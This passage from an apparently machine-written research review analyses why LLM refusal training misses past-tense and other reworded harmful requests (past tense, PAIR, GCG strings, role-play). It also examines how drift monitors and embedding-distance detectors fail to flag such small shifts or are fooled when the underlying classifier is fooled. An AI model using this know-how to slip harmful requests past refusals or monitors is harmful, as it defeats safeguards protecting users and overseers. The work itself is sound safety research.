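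Refusal training in English often carries over to other languages but not to another tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conjecture that this is because a model represents the same concept similarly in different languages, whereas different tenses "necessarily require distinct representations". They base the claim about languages on other researchers' work, but their paper doesn't test the claim about tenses, as it includes no measurements of any model's hidden layers.

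The conjecture should also specify which part of the representation changes. A model must represent a request's language as well as its tense, or it couldn't answer in the right language. Changing either one therefore alters the representation somewhere, but it matters here only if it alters the part that controls refusal. Refusal also doesn't always carry over between languages. For example, GPT-5.1's refusals were much weaker in Hausa.

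*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) provides some evidence from inside four open models. It compares requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. It then identifies the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that were active mainly or only when the past tense succeeded. Switching these heads off lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with only one or two for random heads.

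A few identifiable components therefore account for part of the failure, which fits the idea that models process past-tense requests differently. But most of the failure remained. On Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the rate fell only from 51% to 41%. Park and colleagues also didn't look for a similar effect with translated requests, so the supposed contrast between tenses and languages is still untested.

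### Learned shortcuts

Outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's refusal training. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by doing the training themselves in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (later published at ICML as *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*). They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1, which had no refusal training, on 5,000 illegal instructions paired with refusals and 30,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers.

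The 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse plainly worded requests and gave unsafe replies to 3.5% of new ones. But it gave unsafe replies to 50% of past-tense requests. In both cases, the model gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token.

Wang and colleagues then sampled several replies to each request. Unlike in the earlier attack tests, the success rate fell as the number of replies grew, which implies that the model passed if at least one reply was safe.

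| Model | Past-tense attack success, one reply | Eight replies | Most replies reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 32% | 20% (64 replies) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 29% | 17% (128 replies) |

They conclude that the models already learned enough about safety in their original training, but that refusal training doesn't reliably make them use that knowledge. In their view, "I'm sorry" is such an easy response to learn that a model can rely on superficial cues and never need to use what it knows.

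But the sampling test is easy to pass. A model with only a 5% chance of refusing a request has about a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 independent tries (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), so occasional refusals could be chance rather than a sign that the model recognises harm. Sampling replies to harmless questions about the past would help to distinguish the two, because a model that recognises harm should refuse the harmful questions more often. For a fifth of the past-tense requests, the smaller model apparently gave no safe reply even in 64 tries.

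Wang and colleagues support their account with a standard result about learning:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + *d* + *λ*

Here *d* is the distance between the two kinds of input in the model's internal representation, and *λ* is an error the model can't avoid. A model may do well in training and still fail on reworded requests if *d* is large. The paper plots the models' hidden activity in two dimensions rather than using the formula to predict a failure rate. Plain illegal instructions were clearly separate from helpful ones, but the reworded attacks were mixed in with the helpful ones.

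In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues tested for shortcuts by looking at harmless requests that models refuse. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request once the harmful intent is removed. For example, a request about stealing papers from a filing cabinet becomes one about fetching the papers legally. If a model had learned to refuse only because of the theft, it should answer the harmless version.

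GPT-4o extracted the triggers and rewrote each one at three levels. Level 1 changed the words but kept every object, event and action. Level 2 could drop one of these, and Level 3 could drop any number of them. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the original harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with harmless requests paired with answers. The table shows refusal rates for the harmless versions when the refusals had a weight of 20% in training.

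| Harmless request | Llama 3 Uncensored, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Over-refusal fell with distance from the trigger, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But changing only the wording, at Level 1, lowered it by less than one percentage point. It fell much further only when the rewriting also removed content, so the models seem to have learned to associate refusal with certain subjects and actions more than with exact words. This makes the result hard to apply to rewriting a request in the past tense, which keeps its subject and action.

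Level 3 requests are also vaguer and less suspicious, so the new training may not explain all of the drop. Llama 2 refused far fewer of them even before that training. More importantly, Xue and colleagues measured over-refusal, not missed refusals. A model that depends on triggers might answer a harmful request that lacks them, but they didn't test that. They also identified refusals by keywords, which can make the counts wrong.

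### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A chat model receives the user's message inside a fixed template of special tokens. The tokens after the message mark where it ends and where the reply starts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's hidden activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template. By either position, the model has processed the whole request.

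In the first experiment, leaving out the chat template's closing tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from AdvBench from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B. This suggests that the models form part of their refusal while processing those tokens. However, an incomplete template is unfamiliar to a chat model, which could weaken refusal by itself.

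Their next experiment looked at requests that a model had handled wrongly. At each position, they calculated the average activity for harmful requests that the model refused (**μ**₁) and for harmless requests that it answered (**μ**₂). They then scored the activity **h** for each mishandled request by which average it resembled more:

*s* = cos(**h**, **μ**₁) − cos(**h**, **μ**₂)

A positive score means the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that it had refused mostly scored negative. The activity there reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model had misjudged whether to refuse it. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activity reflected whether the model would refuse.

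Xue and colleagues found that harmless questions the model refused resembled refusal triggers in its hidden layers more than harmless questions it answered did. They took this as a sign that the triggers were causing the refusals. But they measured activity at the final token, where requests that a model refuses may look alike simply because it refuses them, whether or not the triggers caused the refusals.

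To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues used activation steering with a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction taken from the end of the template. Adding these directions separately to Llama 3's activations on harmless requests made it refuse up to 94% and 100% of them, respectively, so refusals alone were not enough to distinguish the two directions.

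They therefore changed the question, asking the model after each request whether the request could cause harm and telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model now had to use an agreeable word if it judged a request harmful, and a word that resembles a refusal if it judged the request harmless. When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the answers changed from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is the strongest evidence in the study that the two directions do different things.

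Zhao and colleagues applied the same measurements to jailbreaks. Optimised strings of characters and ready-made jailbreak templates lowered the refusal signal, but the harm signal often stayed high. Requests rewritten to be persuasive were an exception, as the model's activity on them sometimes resembled its activity on harmless requests. This exception matters here because persuasive rewriting is closer to an ordinary change of wording than an optimised string is.

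The harm signal is also missing from many failures that involve no jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its harm score, averaged over the layers, is positive. They tested it on harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the models had answered, and it flagged 93.9% of them on Llama 2 but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. By this measure, the requests it missed lacked the harm signal, so those failures began before any decision about refusing.

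Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that the results may not hold for larger models. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since found the two directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions are close together in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones. A role-play persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, much as Zhong and Li's steering experiment would suggest.

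An attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the first model answers, had the opposite effect. It suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model still complied. The separate-signals explanation doesn't easily account for this, since an active refusal signal ought to produce a refusal. Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing its reply, apparently too late to make it refuse.

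*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026) compares models before and after instruction training. Harmful and harmless prompts were already distinguishable in the models' hidden activations before this training. Instruction training then strengthened the push towards refusal in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Models may therefore learn to recognize harm mostly from their original training on text, and to refuse mostly from instruction training.

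*SafeDepth* (2026) reports on models that vary how much computation each token gets. A simple classifier reading layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing one decision about a later layer could still turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse, on prompts the classifier had strongly marked as harmful. But 170 other pairs of replies stayed the same, so such reversals are not common.

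### What each explanation predicts

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't show whether a new wording has damaged the harm signal or only the model's use of it, and that these two problems need opposite remedies. If the signal is damaged, the model needs more or better safety data. If it is intact, developers need to repair the read-out, the step from the signal to the model's behaviour. The three explanations predict that different remedies will work.

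| | Missing examples | Learned shortcuts | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More refusals in the new wording** | Should repair that wording | May help, but may also create new shortcuts and over-refusal | Should help if they strengthen the link from harm to refusal |
| **Reasoning before the reply** | No clear prediction | Should help | Should help only if the reasoning controls the reply |
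| **A different read-out** | Little help if the harm signal is missing | Should help if the knowledge is there but unused | Should help |
| **Hidden layers** | The request looks unlike the refused ones | The request looks like harmless ones | The harm signal is present and the refusal signal is weak |

Training on more refusal examples has had mixed results. Park and colleagues fine-tuned open models on refusals of past-tense requests, much as Andriushchenko and Flammarion had done with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 5% refusals in the training mixture, the attack success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B fell only from 51% to 47%. With 30%, it fell to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 12.9%. On Gemma 2 9B, 5% was enough to reduce the attack success rate to zero, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.2 to 43.1. These side effects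 suggest that the models learned to refuse too broadly, since the added examples would probably have done less damage if the models had merely lacked them.

Training on more refusals in ordinary wording does not reliably prevent these attacks either. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of illegal instructions in the training set from 800 to 5,000, the success rate of past-tense attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 66% to 50%, but that of human-written jailbreak templates rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. The larger set also had twelve times as many helpful examples, so refusals made up a smaller share of it, which may explain the rise.

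The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 Uncensored on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with about 22,000 general-purpose instructions, and the model then refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When they replaced the general-purpose instructions with only 248 harmless requests built from the refusal triggers, the model refused 1% of the problems, but attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can attach refusal to the wrong features, and that well-matched examples can partly detach it.

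Training on written reasoning helps too. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step about each illegal instruction, kept the examples that ended in a refusal, and trained the Llama models on them. The success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 50% to 17% on the smaller model and from 40% to 19% on the larger one. The researchers checked that the models could still code, do maths and use tools, but those tests wouldn't detect over-refusal.

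That improvement supports the shortcut explanation, but other methods also work. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the reasoning method cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 21% to 6%, while two methods that train the internal representations directly cut it to 2%. Reasoning also doesn't always help. OpenAI's o1 models often noted that a past-tense request might be harmful and then answered it. The separate-signals explanation would predict this, although a written summary of a model's reasoning isn't a measurement of its hidden layers.

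Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link between the harm and refusal signals by rewarding a model for activating both on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. The training covered the prompt and the first part of the reply, so that the model could still refuse if it recognised harm late. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without an increase in over-refusal. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

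None of these researchers reports the most useful measurement for the past tense, which is the harm signal at the end of the user's instruction in past-tense requests that a model answered. The plots by Wang and colleagues include past-tense requests, but if the plots show activity at the final token, as is common, the requests may look harmless only because the model was about to answer them. If the harm signal is strong at the earlier position, a detector that reads it there could catch these requests. If it is weak, such a detector would miss them too, and developers would have to change what the model learns.

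## Do distance measures notice these changes?

Distance measures easily detect when one kind of prompt replaces another across most of the traffic, but they are much weaker when only a few requests change. Nobody seems to have published how far Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewordings move requests in any embedding. It is plausible that they barely move them, but the evidence comes from more general research into tense and negation, and some of that research suggests the opposite.

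### Three formulas

Cosine distance compares two texts. If their embeddings are **a** and **b**, then

cosine distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Here **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but three are enough for an invented example:

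| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "How do people bake bread?" | (2, 1, 0) |
| "How did people bake bread?" | (2, 1, 1) |
| "What are mortgage rates?" | (0, 1, 2) |

The distance between the two bread questions is 1 − 5/(√5 × √6), or about 0.09. The distance between the first bread question and the mortgage question is 1 − 1/(√5 × √5), or 0.80.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples of embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how close two vectors are. Leong uses the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

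k(**x**, **y**) = exp(−‖**x** − **y**‖² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the score falls. The discrepancy is then

MMD² = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the window) − 2 × (average k between the two)

Suppose each embedding has a single coordinate, σ is 1, the reference contains 0 and 1, and the window contains 2 and 3. The average kernel value is 0.607 within each sample and 0.222 between them, so MMD² is about 0.77. Two samples from the same source would give an MMD² near zero on average.

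The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs only one number per input. In Leong's main detector, this number is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is unsafe. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, then

D = the largest value of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

If the reference scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the window scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, then all the reference scores but only three-quarters of the window scores are at or below 0.4, so D is 0.25. D would still be 0.25 if the last window score were 0.41, because the statistic depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. A prompt that the classifier scores as extremely dangerous therefore raises D no more than one it scores as slightly unusual.

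When only a fraction ε of the window comes from a new source, D is ε times what it would be if the whole window came from that source, and MMD² is ε² times, apart from chance variation. With 5% new prompts, D is a twentieth of its full value and MMD² is a four-hundredth. The cosine distance between two versions of a request isn't diluted this way, but an operator who receives the reworded version doesn't have the original to compare it with.

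### Distance from what?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the past-tense failures in terms of the distance between a request and the examples in refusal training. A drift monitor usually measures something else, such as the distance between current and earlier traffic in a sentence encoder's embedding space. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also measure distances in its hidden layers.

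| Where the distance applies | What the request is compared with | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's learned representation | Refusal-training examples | Mostly the developer, since the examples are rarely public |
| A separate sentence encoder | A sample of earlier traffic | Anyone who can read the traffic |
| The model's hidden layers | Activity on other prompts | Anyone with the model's weights |

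These distances can differ for the same request. A harmful question about the past may be far from anything in the refusal-training data but close to the history questions that users ask every day. The model could then fail to refuse it, and a monitor that measures distance from ordinary traffic could fail to flag it.

### Tense and negation in sentence encoders

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewordings change more than the tense, so they probably move an embedding further than a change from "do" to "did" would. A researcher could easily test this by embedding the 100 requests and their rewordings, then comparing the distances with those between ordinary prompts on the same subject. ParaGuard's paraphrases can't resolve the question, because ParaGuard discarded any with a similarity below 0.60.

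The closest evidence on tense is an older paper, *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019), which reports similarity scores for pairs of short phrases. With BERT, an early language model that produces embeddings, "is visiting" scored 0.84 against "has arrived" and 0.81 against "will arrive". It scored 0.77 against "will leave" and 0.72 against "has left". In both comparisons, the phrase that follows logically from "is visiting" scored higher, but only by 0.03 to 0.05. The paper concludes that embeddings capture some information about tense but that general similarity overwhelms it. Newer encoders may do better, and whole requests may behave differently from two-word phrases.

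An embedding can contain information about tense even if cosine distance barely reflects it. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) describes how to check by training a small classifier to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb from its embedding. If the classifier succeeds, the embedding stores tense in a usable form. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found that cosine similarity mostly captures shallow features, and that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of coordinates. An operator could therefore train a monitor to recognise the past tense, but this would help little by itself because most questions about the past are harmless.

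There is more research on negation, which shows how much meaning a small edit can change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about research grants that differ only in whether funding "may be" or "may very well be" available. Their similarity in an encoder called SONAR is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences reverses its meaning, yet the similarity rises to 0.98. This is a single example, and a short edit has less effect in a long sentence.

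*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports the same pattern in WAVE-7B, a model that matches text with sound, where negating a search query changed its embedding only about 12% as much as replacing the sound it named.

Encoders do often detect negation. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models failed on negated sentences only about 29% of the time. *ALEE* (2026) tested encoders in many languages on pairs of sentences with small differences. Negation was easier to detect than the other three edits, which were substituting an antonym, substituting a broader term, and swapping who did what to whom. Every encoder still failed on a substantial share of the pairs.

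*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) helps explain these mixed results, although it studied a model that matches text with images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the two vectors have equal lengths, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95 (1 − 0.31²/2). So an embedding can move considerably, in a direction that a trained classifier could use, while the cosine distance stays small.

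Other changes to a request's wording probably move its embedding more than a change of tense does. A page of role-play adds many words on new subjects, and a poem replaces much of the original vocabulary. The effect of translation depends on the encoder. LaBSE, one of the best performers in ALEE, was trained to match sentences with their translations, so it should place an English request and its Chinese version close together. An encoder trained only on English might place them far apart. The idea that rewording barely moves an embedding is therefore most plausible for small edits within one language.

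Topic is still a problem when prompts are compared with known harmful ones. *HoloAegis* (2026) is a safety filter that compares embeddings with a set of stored anchors. With 300 anchors, it scored 0.987 on HarmBench, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.625 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its XSTest score was higher with only 30 anchors, at 0.731. The filter seems to do well when harmful prompts have distinctive subjects or wording, and much worse when harmless prompts share them.

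### Distance inside the model

If a model refuses one wording and answers another, even with randomness turned off, its internal activity must differ somewhere. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) looked for such a difference in 13 cases where a model refused one version of a prompt but answered two matched versions. In each case, the researchers took one of the answered versions and replaced its activity at layer 52, over the last 21 aligned positions, with the activity from the refused version. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. The difference at that layer was enough to decide the outcome in those 12 cases, but the experiment doesn't show that the difference was large.

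A hidden-layer distance also depends on which token the researcher measures it at. Given the two signals that Zhao and colleagues found, a harmful request that the model answers can look harmful at the last token of the user's instruction but ordinary at the last token of the chat template.

The order of the text matters too. These models process text from left to right, so words placed after a request can't change the activity at the request's own tokens, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. A monitor that reads only those tokens would miss role-play instructions added after the request.

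A general distance measure also gives no special weight to the directions that control refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts make a model's activity point less towards the refusal direction. A small shift away from that direction could stop a refusal, while a much larger shift caused by a new subject might not affect safety.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measured Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much activity normally varies in each direction. The median was 7.1 for prompts with strings from the GCG attack, and 2.7 for both harmful and harmless prompts without them. Distance therefore made the GCG strings easy to detect but was little help in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A plain question about the past would presumably score closer to the prompts without GCG strings.

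Distance measures can also raise false alarms. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse lie closer to malicious prompts in the hidden layers than normal prompts do. A monitor that flags closeness to malicious prompts would probably flag some of these harmless prompts too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that harmful and harmless prompts separate most clearly in English, so a threshold chosen on English prompts may work less well in other languages.

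### Comparing each email with a clean copy

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive accuracy for a distance measure. They tested it on emails to an AI assistant, looking for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. Their method computes the cosine distance between each email and a clean counterpart, and flags the email if the distance exceeds a threshold. A program chooses the threshold by separating the distances into a low group and a high group.

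The test set contained 25,802 pairs of an injected email and a clean version, and 25,801 pairs of two clean texts. Accuracy ranged from 90.75% to 95.55% across four encoders. The encoders flagged between 1.7% and 5.5% of the pairs in which both texts were clean.

These are good results, but Sekar and colleagues first fine-tuned the encoders on labelled pairs, teaching them to treat clean pairs as similar and injected pairs as dissimilar. "Zero-shot" in the title therefore describes the method only after this training, which a monitor of user requests wouldn't have. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the same encoders without the training, so the results don't show how well ordinary cosine distance would work.

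The method also needs a clean version of every input, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each injected email without the attack. In several of the printed examples, the rewrite removed most of the text, so the distance may partly reflect how much was removed. At least one "clean" version still contains the attack, asking the assistant to send an email to the attacker's chosen address.

A reworded harmful request has no obvious counterpart for comparison. A program can cut the attack out of an injected email, but the past tense in "How did people bake bread?" isn't a separate part of the text. Even if an operator had the request's canonical wording, the distance between the two versions might be small, in which case the method would treat the pair as clean.

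The results also depend on the share of attacks in the test set. The program is designed to flag about half of all pairs, which matches that share. An operator wouldn't know the right share in advance, and it would usually be far lower. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an attack and the Mistral encoder still catches 94.45% of attacks and flags 2.3% of clean emails, as it did in testing. Out of 100,000 emails, it would flag about 94 attacks and 2,300 clean emails, or roughly 24 false alarms for each attack caught.

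### Leong's detectors

Leong's tests are closer to how a working monitor would operate, because the detectors process a stream of prompts and don't need a counterpart for each one. Each of the 800 main runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 of another kind. Depending on the run, these were GPT-4o's paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), known jailbreaks, prompts with GCG strings, or harmful passages placed inside long texts.

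The KS detector eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. The validated detection rate reported earlier is lower, at 86.8%, because it doesn't count the 106 runs with false alarms as detections. The detector needed an average of 28 and 35 prompts to detect the paraphrases with the two smaller classifiers, and 70 and 86 with the two larger ones.

The runs don't show that the detector responded to the paraphrasing itself, because the stream changed from harmless to harmful prompts at the same moment. To isolate the effect of rewording, the stream would have to switch from harmful prompts in their original wording to the same prompts reworded. The data also contained refusals from GPT-4o, which had refused to paraphrase between 14% and 20% of the examples that Leong checked. Removing the refusals he could identify made little difference in a small follow-up.

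The long texts show that the detector can raise an alarm for reasons other than harmful content. The program cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless introductory material in 200 of the 300 examples. The detector still raised alarms after an average of 25 to 47 prompts, depending on the classifier. Leong therefore counts these runs as detections of the introductory material, not the harmful passages.

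The opposite failure occurred when an attack fooled the classifier that supplied the scores. Leong took 22 GCG attacks that had made one of the small classifiers, DeBERTa, rate harmful prompts as safe. A detector using DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks scored about the same as harmless prompts. The set is small, and detectors using the other classifiers' scores weren't reliable on it either. Still, a change of tense could cause the same failure if it makes a classifier rate harmful requests as safer. OpenAI's filters for the o1 models blocked far fewer past-tense requests than present-tense ones, which suggests this is a realistic concern.

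Leong also tested MMD on embeddings from the classifiers' second-to-last layer. It detected the shift in all 120 runs, at the first opportunity. However, the program examined only windows made up entirely of new prompts, so the result doesn't show whether MMD would detect a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones. The false-alarm rate, measured on 30 windows without a shift per classifier, ranged from 0% to 10%.

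To test small amounts of harmful traffic, Leong simulated classifier scores instead of using real prompts. He compared the KS detector with two methods that accumulate evidence over time. CUSUM adds up small deviations from the normal average, and EWMA keeps a running average that gives recent scores more weight.

| Detector | Smallest share of shifted prompts it detected at least 80% of the time | Average delay at that share |
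|---|---|---|
| KS | 20% | 365 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts |

At 4%, about 37 shifted prompts would arrive before CUSUM raised an alarm. At 12%, CUSUM needed 88 prompts in total, while the KS detector needed 1,421 and succeeded in 55% of the simulated streams. Every detector started at the moment of the shift, which is more favourable than real use. The simulation also based its scores on DeBERTa's response to harmful paraphrases, so it assumes that the classifier already scores them differently from harmless prompts.

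CUSUM may lose its advantage on ordinary traffic. Leong tested the detectors on a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run, but its false-alarm rate hardly changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. The KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, the 5.4-fold increase reported earlier, and fell to 2.6% after he recalibrated it on similar traffic.

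Creative writing caused most of the trouble. DeBERTa rated 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed these, but the score distribution of the remaining ones still set off the detector. The style experiments showed that asking for a story or poem can weaken refusal, but most people who ask for one want a story or poem. A monitor will flag these users unless its calibration data includes creative writing, in which case it will treat the style as normal even when it weakens refusal.

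The distance the embeddings moved did not predict how soon the KS detector raised an alarm. Across 12 combinations of classifier and shift, the correlation between the movement of the average embedding and the delay before the alarm was −0.09. With so few combinations, the data are compatible with correlations from −0.63 to 0.51, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

### Was the noise really tiny?

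*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* appears to be strong evidence that a tiny shift in embeddings can ruin a safety classifier. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then added artificial noise (σ = 0.02), which they describe as a turn of about 1°. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, the same as guessing.

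For one of their main kinds of noise, that angle is wrong. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every coordinate, with a typical size of 0.02. The embeddings from the smaller model have 896 coordinates and a length of 1, so the noise has a total length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°. The resulting cosine distance is about 0.14, several times the 0.02 between the grant sentence and its negation in SONAR, although distances in different encoders are only roughly comparable. The paper's own appendix includes the factor of 896 in its signal-to-noise ratio.

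The figure of 1° is correct for another kind of noise in the experiment, which moves every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. This should barely affect the ROC-AUC, because the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The same movement adds nearly the same amount to every score, so their order hardly changes. But the paper reports that every kind of noise caused a collapse. This is hard to reconcile with its formula, so the code may have done something different.

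Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real model updates may behave differently from the noise they used, and that they don't know how far real updates move embeddings.

The experiment also doesn't show that a distance monitor would miss the simulated update. The classifier's average confidence, one possible warning sign, barely changed, falling from 0.85 to 0.73. But an operator who embedded the same comments before and after the update would easily notice Gaussian noise that turned every embedding by 31°.

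## Can the size of a shift show whether it is dangerous?

The size of a shift can't show by itself whether the shift is dangerous. Two shifts of the same size can have opposite effects on safety, and a few hundred reworded requests can multiply the number of unsafe replies while hardly changing a stream of a million requests. A very small shift does limit how far the average rate of unsafe replies can rise. But harmful requests are rare, so this limit is useful only at distances too small for a monitor to measure.

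### Judging a shift after detecting it

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect changes in the images reaching a classifier. They note that without further assumptions, a shift can reduce a model's performance by any amount, although in practice inputs shift constantly and the changes are often benign.

Two of their harmless cases were easy to detect. In one, the reference sample showed objects from one side and the new sample showed them from the other. The tests clearly distinguished the samples, but the classifier was just as accurate on both. The other case was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with separate training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set, and a statistical test gave a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ that chance alone would produce a difference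 this large. That is strong evidence that the sets differ, but the difference did no harm.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a check for telling malignant shifts from benign ones:

1. Train a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones.
2. Select the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new.
3. Obtain the correct labels for those inputs.
4. Compare the labels with the original model's answers, and treat the shift as malignant if the model is often wrong.

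The first two steps use only the inputs, so they can detect what is new but not whether the model handles it badly, which requires labels. In these experiments, the number of labels needed was only between a thousandth and a hundredth of the sample size, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that having any source of correct labels is a strong assumption.

For refusals, a reviewer would read the model's replies to the most unusual new prompts and mark any unsafe compliance. This could work well if much of the traffic used a dangerous wording. But if a cooking assistant's users had also switched from bread to roast goose, the second classifier might select mostly goose recipes, and the reviewer would never see the few reworded harmful requests.

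A shift is also hard to detect when it affects only a small proportion of inputs. When a shift affected 10% of the images, the best detector overall detected it 28% of the time with 200 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. When it affected all of them, the rates were 70% and 86%.

### A few requests among a million

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) shows exactly how ordinary traffic hides a small change. Its kernel assigns each prompt a point in an abstract space, and the MMD is the distance between the average points of two bodies of text. Suppose a share ε of the traffic consists of harmful requests in wording H, and those requests all change to wording R. The rest of the traffic, B, stays the same. If **μ** stands for an average point, then

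old average = (1 − ε)**μ**_B + ε**μ**_H

new average = (1 − ε)**μ**_B + ε**μ**_R

new average − old average = ε(**μ**_R − **μ**_H)

The ordinary traffic cancels out, which leaves

MMD(old traffic, new traffic) = ε × MMD(H, R)

Squaring both sides gives the factor of ε² for MMD².

Both factors on the right can be small. The reworded requests may be a tiny share of the traffic, and the two wordings may be close together.

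In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 2,000 are harmful, and 1% of the harmful ones succeed, producing 20 unsafe replies. Then 600 of the harmful requests change to a wording that succeeds 57% of the time, the rate for a single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o. Those 600 produce 342 unsafe replies and the other 1,400 produce 14, for a total of 356. The table compares this with a change of topic among harmless requests.

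| | No change | 600 harmful requests reworded | 50,000 harmless requests on a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic that changed | 0% | 0.06% | 5% |
| Unsafe replies | 20 | 356 | 20 |
| Success rate among harmful requests | 1% | 17.8% | 1% |

If both changes moved the affected requests equally far, the MMD would be 83 times as large for the harmless change as for the dangerous one. The real gap would probably be wider, since a new topic usually moves an embedding further than a new tense does. A threshold low enough to catch the rewording would therefore also flag every seasonal change in what people cook.

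Collecting more data would not help much. Even with two samples of a million requests each, chance alone typically produces a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of about 0.0012, twice the most that the rewording could add.

An operator could get a much stronger signal by monitoring only the harmful requests. The rewording changed 30% of those, so the MMD would be 500 times as large. But a program would first have to identify harmful requests however they were worded, and OpenAI's input filters for the o1 models mostly failed to do this for requests in the past tense.

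### What a small shift guarantees

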